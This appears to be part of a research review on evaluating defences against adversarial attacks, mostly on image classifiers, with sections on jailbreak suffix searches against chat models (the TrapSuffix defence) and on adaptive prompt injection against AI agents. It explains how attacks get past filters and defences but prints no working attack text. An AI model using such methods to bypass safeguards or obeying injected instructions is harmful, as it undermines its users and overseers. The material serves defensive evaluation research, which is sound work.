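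Ruan and colleagues conclude that LoRA is the most robust of the five against attacks built on other models. The last column supports this, but when each model faces an attack built on itself, LoRA scores about the same as the other two adapters. Their attack was also weak, with five steps and a budget of about 2.5/255, while Pulfer and colleagues used 50 steps and up to 8/255. This may be why the LoRA models tested by Pulfer and colleagues kept so much less accuracy.

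### A zero on a language model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In one family of jailbreaks, the attacker searches for a short suffix of tokens (words or fragments of words) to append to the request. These suffixes often look like gibberish. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defends against them with a LoRA adapter, trained so that an attacker's search tends either to get stuck or to pick up one of 100 rare "trap" strings that the defender can recognise.

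An attack designed to produce suffixes that work on several models succeeded for 89%, 38% and 81% of harmful requests on three undefended models. Suffixes built on the base models succeeded for 0% of requests on the LoRA-defended versions of all three.

This adapter has the same rank as the LoRA adapters in the two image experiments, and it also corrects the query and value matrices in each attention layer. So the number of trained weights can't explain why base-model attacks worked against the image adapters but failed against this one. Du and colleagues trained their adapter to interfere with attacks, while the image adapters only learned to classify. A suffix may also depend more on the exact weights than an altered image does, because the attacker has to choose whole tokens and can't change every part of the input slightly. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

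The zero success rate applies to an attacker who knows only the base model. Du and colleagues also ran the same attack directly on the defended models, where it produced 91 harmful answers. They count an attack as successful only if the model gives a harmful answer and the prompt contains no trap string. All 91 prompts contained one, so the reported success rate was again zero. With three models and 100 requests each, the defended models apparently gave harmful answers to about 30% of requests, compared with 69% for the undefended ones.

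Tracing probably doesn't explain the zero for suffixes built on the base models. Those suffixes most likely just failed, since in a smaller test with another attack, none of the suffixes built on an undefended model contained a trap string. But a reader who sees both zeros side by side would think they mean the same thing.

Across five attacks and three models, the defended versions gave 124 harmful answers in what should be 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, and about 1% escaped tracing. The undefended models averaged 53%. The defence therefore seems to help a good deal against standard attacks run directly on it, though much less than a headline figure of "below 0.01%" suggests. That figure appears to be a mistake, since the average in the results table is 0.01 as a proportion, or 1%.

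Du and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the traps. They gave the attacker between 20% and 100% of the trap strings to avoid, and no attack succeeded on any of 25 requests. With the full list, none of the suffixes contained a trap, so tracing can't explain why those attacks failed. Raising the number of search steps from 500 to as many as 4,000 didn't help the attacker either.

This is better evidence than the transfer result, but there isn't much of it. The tests used one model and one attack, GCG, which had succeeded on only 28% of requests when that model was undefended, while two other attacks had succeeded on 89% and 94%. GCG failed in all 25 attempts on the defended model, but with so few attempts, even its true success rate could still be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence). One of the stronger attacks got untraced harmful answers from the defended model on 5% of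 requests without knowing the traps, and nobody has reported how often it succeeds when given the full list of traps.

### Defences that fail together

Attacks can also carry over between defences that were built separately. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, put eight purifiers (steps that clean an image before classification) in front of the same ordinary classifier. Attacks built on the classifier alone, with a budget of 4/255, fooled the purified systems on 5% to 33% of images. The team then built attacks through a ninth purifier, which adds noise to an image and removes it again with a generative model. Those attacks fooled the eight purified systems on 58% to 96% of images.

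The eight include JPEG compression and a filter that averages neighbouring pixels. Neither has learned weights, yet the attacks' success rates were 82% and 94%. The systems share a classifier, which Wang and colleagues kept the same so that only the purifier varied. The shared classifier can't fully explain these rates, because attacks built on it alone did much worse. The choice of substitute purifier also mattered. Attacks built through the averaging filter fooled a system with DiffPure, another generative purifier, on only 7% of images, while those built through the ninth purifier fooled it on 64%.

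They used a small budget because an attack at 16/255 may succeed just by damaging the image, which would hurt almost any model. This is also a concern, though a smaller one, at the 10/255 budget that Zheng and colleagues used.

A second experiment, by Wang and colleagues, swapped the image encoder in a system that answers questions about pictures, leaving the language model and the connection between the two unchanged. The encoders were plain CLIP and three versions of it with separate adversarial training, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP. The table shows the percentage of questions that each system got wrong under attack, using only questions that all four had answered correctly beforehand.

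| Attack built with | Scored with CLIP | Scored with FARE | Scored with TeCoA | Scored with SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

FARE looks invulnerable when judged only by attacks from CLIP. Attacks from SimCLIP, which require no access to FARE, reveal most of the weakness that a direct attack finds. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shared aim of robust training, but the three encoders also share an origin in CLIP, which may contribute. Robust classifiers with different architectures showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

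### Measuring each pair in both directions

A raw transfer rate is hard to compare across targets because some models resist every attack better than others. Wang and colleagues therefore divide it by the success rate of an attack built directly on the target:

$$\text{normalised transfer}(s\to t)=\frac{\text{success on }t\text{ of attacks built on }s}{\text{success on }t\text{ of attacks built on }t}$$

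This ratio is 11.8/13.8, or 86%, from SimCLIP to FARE, zero from CLIP to FARE, and 6% from FARE to CLIP. As with the transfer gap, a weak direct attack makes the transfer look more complete than it is.

The purifier experiment shows why an evaluator should also test attacks from g on f. Attacks on the bare classifier fooled the system with DiffPure on only 6% of images, but attacks built through the ninth purifier also fooled the bare classifier on 88%. Many of the images that get past a purifier evidently exploit weaknesses the classifier already had, and attacks on the classifier alone usually miss them. The 6% result by itself might have suggested that purification gave the system different weaknesses. When attacks from g rarely fool f, as with FARE and CLIP, the defence may have replaced f's weaknesses with different ones.

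An evaluator can't predict either result from the number of shared weights or from results on another pair of models, so they have to measure transfer for each pair f and g and state the attack and budget used. Near-complete transfer in both directions is also informative, once the evaluator has checked that the adapter was switched on.

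## When do the two models agree by construction, and how can one tell?

Two models agree by construction on an input when their design forces their outputs to match there. Some defences do this deliberately. A gated wrapper returns f's own output whenever the gate stays closed, and some defences never change f's answer. The models can also match by mistake. If an evaluator forgets to switch an adapter on, f and g are the same model, so every attack carries over in both directions. A match that the design forces is not evidence about robustness, because the experiment couldn't have come out differently. It is still useful as a check on the experiment, since a difference where the design rules one out means that there is a mistake in the code or in our understanding of the defence.

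### When the gate stays closed

ReACT-CLIP's gate adds two numbers for each image. The first measures how much further CLIP's representation moves under strong noise than under weak noise. The second measures how much CLIP's label probabilities change when the image is slightly distorted, blurred and recoloured. If the sum is below 0.7, the gate stays closed.

Now take an altered image that fools f and leaves the gate closed. However good the correction is, g returns f's wrong answer, because the correction never ran. Let S(ε) be the share of test inputs for which at least one change within the budget does both. Then

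$$\text{robust accuracy}(g,\epsilon)\le 1-S(\epsilon)$$

An attacker can therefore ignore the correction and look for images that fool f while keeping the gate's sum below 0.7. If such images existed for 80% of test inputs (an invented figure), even a perfect correction would leave g with at most 20% robust accuracy. A text guard that never receives the image is an extreme case, since no change to the image can trigger it.

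Figures from Malik and colleagues give a rough idea of how often this happens when the attacker isn't aiming for it. They attacked only the images that CLIP classified correctly, 66.52% of the total. At a budget of 1/255, the gate missed 6.76% of the attacked images, or about 4.5% of all images. CLIP still classified 3.40% of all images correctly under attack, and the gate may have missed some of those. So between about 1% and 4.5% of all images fooled CLIP and left the gate closed, and an attacker who aimed for this would probably find more.

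The closed gate also limits how much clean accuracy g can lose. It stayed closed for 95.44% of the clean images that CLIP got right, and g must get those right too. The other 4.56% amount to about 3 points of accuracy, so the reported loss of 1.14 points is possible, while a loss of 5 points would have suggested a bug. (These are averages over twelve datasets, so the limit is approximate.)

Much of the wrapper's good clean accuracy therefore comes from the gate. A simpler gate that used only the noise measurement stayed closed for 74.22% of these images, and clean accuracy was 62.52%. Adding the second measurement and adjusting the threshold raised clean accuracy to 65.38% without changing the correction.

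The gate's measurements use random noise, so an image near the threshold may open the gate on one run and not on the next. To check the equality directly, the evaluator therefore has to record the gate's decision in the same run as the output.

### Defences that keep the base model's answer

Suppose that g may change f's confidence but always returns the same top label. Then f and g are right or wrong together on every input and for every change δ. The minimum in the formula for robust accuracy runs over the same ones and zeros for both models, so

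$$\text{robust accuracy}(g,\epsilon)=\text{robust accuracy}(f,\epsilon)\quad\text{for every }\epsilon$$

If an experiment finds that g is more robust than f, the attack on g must have missed adversarial examples that exist.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a defence that comes close to this description. Their anti-adversary layer first asks the base model for its label ŷ. It then runs something like PGD in reverse, changing the image to make the model more confident in that label:

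$$\gamma^{k+1}=\gamma^{k}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\gamma^k}L\big(f(x+\gamma^{k}),\hat{y}(x)\big),\qquad \gamma^{0}=0$$

After K steps, usually two, the defended model returns f(x + γ^K). The layer subtracts the gradient's sign at each step, whereas PGD adds it. The layer uses the predicted label ŷ because the true label isn't available. If an attacker has already made f classify a panda as a gibbon, the layer makes f more confident that it's a gibbon.

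Alfarra and colleagues added the layer to five robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and ran AutoAttack directly on the defended systems. Measured accuracy rose by about 19 points on average, and from 60.53% to 79.21% for one classifier, AWP.

Alfarra and colleagues' own paper contains the argument against reading this as a gain in robustness. In explaining why the layer doesn't harm clean accuracy, they point out that the defended model g, by construction, correctly classifies everything that the undefended model f does. If that also holds for attacked images, g is at least as robust as f. They later note that an attacker who knows about the layer can simply fool f, because the same image will fool g, so g is at most as robust as f. Together, the two statements make the robust accuracies equal. But the paper presents f's robustness only as a lower bound on g's, and it derives that bound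 from the second statement, which gives an upper bound.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that the layer "inherits the decision boundary" of the base model and that any measured gain must be obfuscation. The layer makes the model highly confident almost everywhere, which leaves little signal for an attack that relies on changes in confidence. When they used the RayS attack, f and g both scored 66.6%. We should expect this match, because RayS uses only the predicted label and the two models always predict the same one.

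The transfer gap also reveals the problem. If the layer preserves every decision, images built on f, the plain AWP classifier, must reduce g to the same 60.53% accuracy as f. AutoAttack run directly on g left its accuracy at 79.21%, so the transfer gap is 60.53 − 79.21 = −18.68 points. A negative gap is a sign of a badly built attack, so an evaluator could have spotted the failure without designing a new attack.

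Alfarra and colleagues also argue that attackers of commercial services often receive only the model's predictions, so robustness to such attackers matters in practice. They analyze SimBA, an attack that tries small changes in random directions and keeps those that raise the loss. Under some assumptions, they prove that SimBA needs more queries to make the same progress against g than against f. The two models can still have equal robust accuracy, because g's adversarial examples can be just as numerous but harder for SimBA to find. However, the benefit depends on the attacker using confidence scores, which RayS doesn't do.

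### How nearly does the layer preserve decisions?

The equality requires g to predict the same label as f on every image an attacker could submit, and the real layer does so only approximately. Its usual step α is 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 38 brightness levels, whereas the attacker may change each pixel by at most eight levels. Steps that large can overshoot into a region where the model assigns another label. Croce and colleagues found that decisions occasionally changed, which they attributed to numerical inaccuracies, and that a smaller step eliminated these changes.

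Clean accuracy gives a first check. It was identical with and without the layer for three of the five CIFAR-10 classifiers and fell by 0.04 and 0.03 points for the other two, a net loss of four and three images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-100, the layer left one classifier's accuracy unchanged and lowered another's from 59.37% to 58.42%, so it must have changed at least 95 of the second classifier's answers. These are net figures, so more answers may have changed.

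Even a complete count of changed answers on clean images wouldn't settle the matter. Let D(ε) be the share of test inputs that have at least one allowed change on which one model is right and the other wrong. For all other inputs, the two models survive or fail together, so

$$\left|\text{robust accuracy}(g,\epsilon)-\text{robust accuracy}(f,\epsilon)\right|\le D(\epsilon)$$

D may be much larger than the disagreement on clean images, because attackers look for images near the boundary between two labels, where a small numerical difference can change the label. The evaluator should therefore also count disagreements on attacked images.

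The layer fails this test on CLIP. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, it lowered clean accuracy from 66.52% to 61.93% and raised accuracy on images built to fool plain CLIP at 1/255 from 3.40% to 14.15%. A decision-preserving layer would have left both figures unchanged, so the equality argument doesn't apply to CLIP. The 10.75-point gain isn't evidence of robustness, because the attacks targeted CLIP without the layer.

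### One network under two names

Software can make f and g identical even when the design doesn't. Many developers add adapters with Hugging Face's PEFT library. The library's *Quicktour* explains that PEFT replaces the chosen layers of a model in place to save memory, "so your base model is now modified". If a script stores the original model as "base" and the adapted one as "defended", both names may now refer to a network with the adapter switched on. A user in the forum thread *How to unload an adapter in PEFT?* seems to have run into the same behaviour when loading a trained adapter.

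The opposite mistake leaves the defence out of both models. By default, a new LoRA adapter starts with B = 0, so W + BA equals W, and Hugging Face describes the adapter as a "no-op" until someone trains it. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* says a common error is to load a trained adapter with the function meant for creating a new one. The evaluator then tests an untrained adapter. A model can also hold several adapters, and one that the evaluator hasn't activated by name has no effect.

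Removing an adapter can also produce the wrong model. According to Hugging Face's *Tuners*, the command `unload` returns the base model without its adapters, whereas `merge_and_unload` permanently adds the adapters to the base weights. The guide recommends `merge_and_unload` for anyone who wants "the base model as a standalone model", which a hurried reader could take to mean the undefended one. The merged model has the same architecture as the original, so inspecting its structure won't reveal the mistake. Both commands return a new model, and a script that doesn't store it may still be using the adapter.

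It's often convenient to use one network for both roles. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* switches adapters off for one block of code and on again when the block ends, so the network is f inside the block and g outside it. An evaluator who puts the attack code in the wrong place builds the attack on the wrong model.

| Mistake | Attack really built on | Models really scored | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
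| Both names lead to the adapted network | g | g and g | The scores match, and the "undefended" model looks robust |
| Adapter is off, inactive or untrained | f | f and f | The scores match, and the defence looks useless |
| "Undefended" copy contains a merged adapter | g | g and g | The scores match apart from rounding |
| Attack code calls the base model inside the wrapper | f | f and g | Clean scores look normal, but the "adaptive" attack is oblivious |

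A bypassed wrapper is the hardest of these cases to notice because f and g do differ. The supposedly adaptive attack does no better than the oblivious one, so the transfer gap is near zero and the defence appears to have passed its most demanding test.

Attack libraries can cause a related error. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it fails to fool the model or if the model was already wrong. Croce and colleagues point out that many of the "attacked" images passed to g are therefore clean when f is fairly robust. One defence they tested, SODEF, adds a layer to a robust classifier that scored 53.9% on its own. SODEF scored 60.9% on the images AutoAttack returned, but 52.2% when the researchers kept every altered image, whether or not it had fooled the classifier. Counting the attacked images that are identical to their originals reveals the problem.

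### Checking which model is running

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file or a list of numbers, and changing even one number almost always changes it. Hashing each layer of f's weights before and after adding the defence shows whether the software altered them. With a wrapper, all the hashes should match. A merged adapter should change only the hashes of the layers it was attached to. The defence in *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the final linear layer, so only that layer's hash should change.

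Matching hashes don't prove that the defence is off, because with an unmerged LoRA adapter the base weights have the same hash whether or not the adapter is active. PEFT's status report lists which adapters are enabled, active and merged. It marks a model as "irregular" if, for example, an adapter is merged in some layers but not in others. Hugging Face warns that such a model's outputs are probably wrong.

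Hashes should also cover stored values that aren't trained weights. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, keep running averages that change during training. PEFT doesn't save these averages with the adapter by default, so a reloaded g may differ from the one the developer trained.

The evaluator should then run the same inputs through both models and count how many outputs differ. For the anti-adversary layer, this means comparing scores as well as labels, because the labels are supposed to match. Small differences can have harmless causes, such as random sampling, or rounding after someone merges an adapter into compressed weights. Running f twice and comparing the outputs shows how large those differences normally are. It's safest to save f's outputs from a fresh copy before any of the defence's code has run.

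An evaluator can check whether an attack bypasses the wrapper by logging every call to the defence while the attack runs. PGD-10 computes ten gradients per image, so an attack on g should call the defence at least ten times for each image or batch. If there are no calls, the attack ran on f. Running time is a cruder check. Croce and colleagues found that the anti-adversary layer increased prediction time eightfold, so an attack on g that finishes as quickly as one on f probably never called the layer. The expected number of calls shows that the defence ran, but the attack may still have computed its gradients without accounting for the defence.

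The most useful control is an identity wrapper, which runs all the defended system's code but returns f's output unchanged. Its results should be identical to f's on clean images and under every attack. If they aren't, something other than the defence is affecting the comparison, such as a different way of resizing images. An untrained LoRA adapter is already an identity wrapper. For ReACT-CLIP, the evaluator can make one by setting the gate's threshold so high that the gate never opens. But if the wrapper and PGD draw random numbers from the same generator, drawing the wrapper's noise changes PGD's starting points, and the two models receive different attacks.

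An identity wrapper gives zero difference whether the code runs it or bypasses it, so the evaluator needs a second wrapper that is certain to change the result if it runs. One that always answers "cat" works, since accuracy should fall to the share of cats in the test set. For LoRA, Hugging Face documents a debugging option that turns off the zero initialisation, so even an untrained adapter should change the outputs.

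### The inputs that can carry an effect

Once these checks pass, agreement by design helps to locate the defence's effect. When both models receive the same images, the defence can correct answers or make them wrong only on the images it acts on. Suppose the gate opens on 500 of 10,000 images, and the defence corrects 200 answers and makes 100 wrong. Overall accuracy rises by only one point, although the defence changed whether the answer was right on 60% of the images it acted on. The other 9,500 images make the effect look smaller and provide evidence only about the gate, which gave the defence no chance to fix f's errors on them.

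These counts are hard to compare between defences because each gate selects its own inputs. A defence whose gate opens only on obvious attacks may correct a larger share of those inputs than one whose gate also opens on difficult cases, even if the second defence corrects more images overall. An attacker can also change which inputs open the gate, so the evaluator has to redo the counts for each attack.

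## What happens when the attack is aimed at the whole defended system?

To separate a real gain from a transfer gap, an evaluator needs R(g, A_g), the defended model's accuracy under an adaptive attack. An evaluator who runs PGD on g instead of f can still greatly overestimate g's robustness, because many defences mask their gradients, often by accident.

### What the attack has to account for

An adaptive attack on ReACT-CLIP, for example, has to cover a gate, a correction step and random noise in both. The evaluator has to look both for images that fool CLIP while the gate stays closed and for images that open the gate and fool the corrected system. The gate's decision has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image almost never changes a yes-or-no answer. The attack can instead target the number that the gate compares with its threshold, because that number changes more gradually.

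Random noise makes a system give different answers to the same image. A single gradient reflects a single draw of the noise, and an image that fools the system on one draw may fail on the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over k draws, r₁ to r_k:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L(g(x;r),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(g(x;r_j),y\big)$$

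In their study of test-time defences, Croce and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence generates its noise but can't see the state of the random number generator. Evaluators should therefore score the finished adversarial images using freshly drawn noise.

For steps with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, an alternative to Uesato and colleagues' random nudges is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to get the system's answer but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. If a preprocessing step T changes the image only slightly, the attack can pretend, for the gradient alone, that T returns the image unchanged:

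$$\nabla_x L\big(f(T(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_z L\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=T(x)}$$

The approximation affects only where the attack looks. The real system still decides whether an image counts as a success.

Defences that run an optimisation on each image are harder still. The anti-adversary layer takes two gradient steps per image, and other defences take as many as 40. An exact gradient has to pass back through all of those steps and may vanish or explode, while BPDA tends to get less accurate as the number of steps grows. A defence that makes each prediction 400 times slower also slows down every step of the attack, so the evaluator may be tempted to stop early.

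### Nine defences that compute something new for each image

Croce and colleagues examined nine defences of this kind, published between 2020 and 2022. Some change the image before classifying it, and others adjust values inside the network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. The last column compares the defended system's prediction time with the base model's.

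| Defence | What it does to each input | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy found | Base model alone | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes the features through a layer designed to settle at stable points | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the network's internal values | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD | Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
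| Anti-adversary layer | Makes the model more confident in its own label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| SOAP | Changes the image until two distorted copies get similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Changes the image until a second network rates it as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-Purifier | Does the same with a separately trained detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
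| Contrastive purification | Changes the image so that its distorted copies resemble one another | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every claimed accuracy was too high, and four of the nine fell by more than half. Most of the attacks were versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, but each defence needed a different approach. The developers of closed-loop control had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradients were too hard to compute. When Croce and colleagues repeated the original test, which attacked only the base model, the defended system kept 34.5% accuracy. An attack using a rough approximation of the gradient, which ignored how the defence had arrived at its corrections, cut this to 9.5%, and a stronger version cut it to 5.6%.

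ADP had the reverse problem. Its original evaluation used BPDA, although every step of the defence has a proper gradient. Using the real gradients, averaged over 200 draws of the noise, reduced accuracy from the reported 69.7% to 33.7%. In the original tests of SOAP, the one-step fast gradient sign method often did more damage than PGD. This was a warning sign, because an attack that can take many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step. Croce and colleagues averaged gradients over all the intermediate images that SOAP produces and ran the attack for 1,000 steps, which reduced SOAP's accuracy to 3.7%.

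The original evaluation of AID-Purifier included a direct attack, but that attack did no better than the oblivious one. Croce and colleagues' results for AID-Purifier show how much the choice of attack matters. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and the attack budget for it here is 12/255.

| Dataset | Base model | With purifier, attack built on base model | With purifier, direct attack |
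|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the purifier appears to raise accuracy by 6.7 points under the oblivious attack but lower it by 5.5 points under the direct one. On SVHN, it seems to help. A longer direct attack reduced the defended model's accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%, which leaves a real gain of 14.5 points. The purifier's developers had reported a gain of 27 points, and the attack built on the base model suggests a gain of 51.5. But the SVHN base model was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues say that ordinary adversarial training gets more than 40% on the same task without a purifier.

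They conclude that none of the nine defences significantly improves on static defences, which are models that stay fixed at prediction time. ADP's real gain of 33.7 points is compatible with this because ADP started from a classifier with no robustness and finished far behind an adversarially trained classifier such as the one under HD, which kept 63.0% on its own with no added delay. In all five cases where the base model was already robust, the defence added no robustness.

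The further claim that four defences weaken their base models is less certain. Three of the four losses are two points or less, and most of these tests used 1,000 images, so chance could explain them. However, a larger version of SODEF also scored below its base model, at 64.20% against 66.56%. The AID-Purifier result is more certain because the loss is larger and appears on two datasets.

Different attacks worked best on different defences, so Croce and colleagues recommend running several: attacks transferred from the base model and from other models, black-box attacks, and direct attacks, with BPDA or EoT where the defence requires them. They want a defence to be more robust than its base model under black-box attacks too, and the anti-adversary layer was not.

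### Accuracy and computing time

In 2023, Singh and colleagues compared two of these defences again, alongside their own defence, RFI, which rewrites the final layer once and then adds no work at prediction time. All the base models were robustly trained and had the same architecture. The accuracies were measured under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with a budget of 8/255.

| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time per image |
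|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.53% | 31.08% | 0.38 ms |
| With anti-adversary layer | 58.70% | 30.10% | 2.97 ms |
| With SODEF | 57.23% | 30.56% | 0.73 ms |
| With RFI | 60.72% | 31.29% | 0.38 ms |

Singh and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, but their figures for the two older defences agree with those of Croce and colleagues. Neither defence improves accuracy, despite the extra computation. RFI itself gains only 1.19 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on CIFAR-100.

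Another of their experiments shows that the attack on the base model can be the weaker one. They ran PGD on a smaller network and on the same network with RFI, then tested both networks on each set of images. One version of the base model, trained with the Carlini-Wagner loss, had 40.01% accuracy on the images made by attacking it directly but only 3.92% on those made by attacking the RFI system. The two networks differ only in the final layer, so the direct attack evidently failed to find most of the base model's adversarial examples.

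The RFI system kept 42.56% accuracy under the attack aimed at it. Singh and colleagues take the base model's collapse as evidence for RFI and as proof that it doesn't work by obscuring gradients. That seems premature, because RFI may have repaired a very fragile network, or PGD may be failing on the defended system just as it failed on the base model. In either case, the apparent gain of 2.55 points, from 40.01% to 42.56%, means little.

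### Language models that read untrusted text

For language models, adaptive attacks usually rewrite text instead of following gradients. A prompt injection hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads during a task for its user, such as an email or a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks can overturn the results of fixed tests of language-model defences. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks for seven defences against prompt injection. Some of these defences add reminders to the prompt or screen incoming text without changing the model's weights, and one retrains the model.

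They first tried five fixed attacks, written in advance, on 420 simulated cases involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. They then ran six adaptive attacks, which revise the injected text in response to what the defended agent does. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among the attacks of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

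Part of that increase has nothing to do with the defences. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases per model, and they chose cases in which the undefended model had already proved vulnerable. The highest success rate against undefended Qwen3-4B also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%. That model had no defence for the attacks to adapt to, so the choice of cases and generally stronger attacks could account for more than half of the 20.1-point average rise. The rate against undefended Llama-3.1-8B rose by 4.5 points.

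The averages also hide large differences between defences. PIGuard, a filter that screens retrieved text for injected instructions, let through at most 5.7% of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, but the best adaptive attack succeeded in 50% of cases. With only 40 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, but the choice of cases can't explain such a large increase. Sandwiching places the retrieved text between reminders of the user's task. The highest success rate against it was 25.5% with fixed attacks and 27.5% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 10% with both.

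A filter of this sort checks whether a text looks like an injection, so an attacker who can see the results can keep rewording the same instruction until it no longer looks like one. RETA, the defence proposed by He et al., instead retrains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. The highest success rate of any adaptive attack against RETA on Qwen3-4B was 7.5%, or three of 40 cases. The attackers in these tests saw only the agent's behaviour and had a limited number of attempts, typically 80 to 260 per case for the attacks with a fixed allowance. An attacker with the model's weights and more time might do better against any of these defences, including RETA.

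### AutoAttack and its blind spot

Designing a new attack for every defence is a lot of work, so many researchers run AutoAttack instead. It combines versions of APGD that use different loss functions with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square, which tries random changes and uses only the model's scores. RobustBench ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep the ranking reliable, it excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or optimise during prediction. Many wrappers fall into one of these groups, but researchers can still run AutoAttack on them.

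Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe defended systems that gradient attacks made look far more robust than they were. They froze an ordinary classifier, put a small image-cleaning network in front of it and trained only the new network, with a small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The undefended and defended systems therefore shared all of the classifier's weights. On CIFAR-10, standard PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced one classifier's accuracy from 91% to 0% without the front end, but only to 88% with it. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks reduced the defended system's accuracy to 75%. The front end had no rounding, compression or other step known to block gradients, so an evaluator could not have spotted the problem from its design.

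AutoAttack still caught this version, because Square reduced it to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues then trained three such systems and had each prediction come from one of them at random. This blunted Square as well, since a random search can't easily tell whether a change in the score came from its own change to the image or from a different model answering. With the best of these ensembles, they got the following accuracies:

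| Dataset | No attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack | Best RobustBench score without extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 74% | 5% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 54% | 3% | 36.9% |
| ImageNet | 82% | 63% | 0% | 59.6% |

Judged by AutoAttack, a few hours' work on a standard classifier would have rivalled the best robust models in the world.

The adaptive attack that exposed them was simple. It used BPDA to ignore the front end when computing gradients, since the front end hardly changes the image.

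An evaluator can also build the images on the bare classifier f and transfer them to the defended system g, which works for the same reason. Here the transfer attack beats a gradient attack on g, the opposite of the usual pattern. It still counts as adaptive because the evaluator chose it after studying how the defence works.

AutoAttack can even rank models in the wrong order. Boytsov and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with classifiers already adversarially trained at three budgets. A larger training budget normally makes a classifier more robust. Each row gives the accuracy of a randomised ensemble at an attack budget of 8/255.

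| Budget used in training | AutoAttack | Attack transferred from the bare classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The first two AutoAttack scores are too close to tell apart with 500 test images. The third is clearly lower, even though that ensemble withstands the transferred attack best.

A check that takes little compute would have revealed the problem. Boytsov and colleagues increased the budget until the attacker could set every pixel to any value, and the defended models' accuracy still didn't fall to zero. No classifier can recognise an image the attacker has completely replaced, so the attack must have been failing.

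### Testing the attack itself

A check like that one can reveal a broken attack, but passing it doesn't show that the attack is strong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a more demanding check, the binarization test, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. It plants adversarial examples in a slightly modified copy of the defended model and checks whether the attack can find them. The steps for a single test image x are as follows.

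1. Make random copies of x with changes well inside the budget, and label these and x itself as class 0. Make other random copies that use the whole budget, and label them as class 1.
2. Run all the copies through every layer of the defended model except the last, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new final layer to separate the two classes of features without a single error. If that proves impossible, skip the image.
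4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from x, and record whether it finds an input within the budget that the model puts in class 1.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, and record whether any of them succeeds.

If φ stands for the retained layers and r for the new final layer, the modified model is

$$h(x)=r(\varphi(x)),\qquad h(x)=0,\qquad h(x_b)=1\;\text{ for every planted copy }x_b\text{ with }\|x_b-x\|_\infty=\epsilon$$

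So h has at least one adversarial example for x by construction, and if the attack can't find any, the attack is at fault. The test score is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so that its outputs have the same range as the original model's, because some attacks fail when outputs are very large or very small, and the test should preserve that difficulty.

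For a wrapper or an adapter, φ has to include the defence. Otherwise the test measures how well the attack works on the base model. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the test for models with a linear final layer and say that unusual defences will need their own versions of it.

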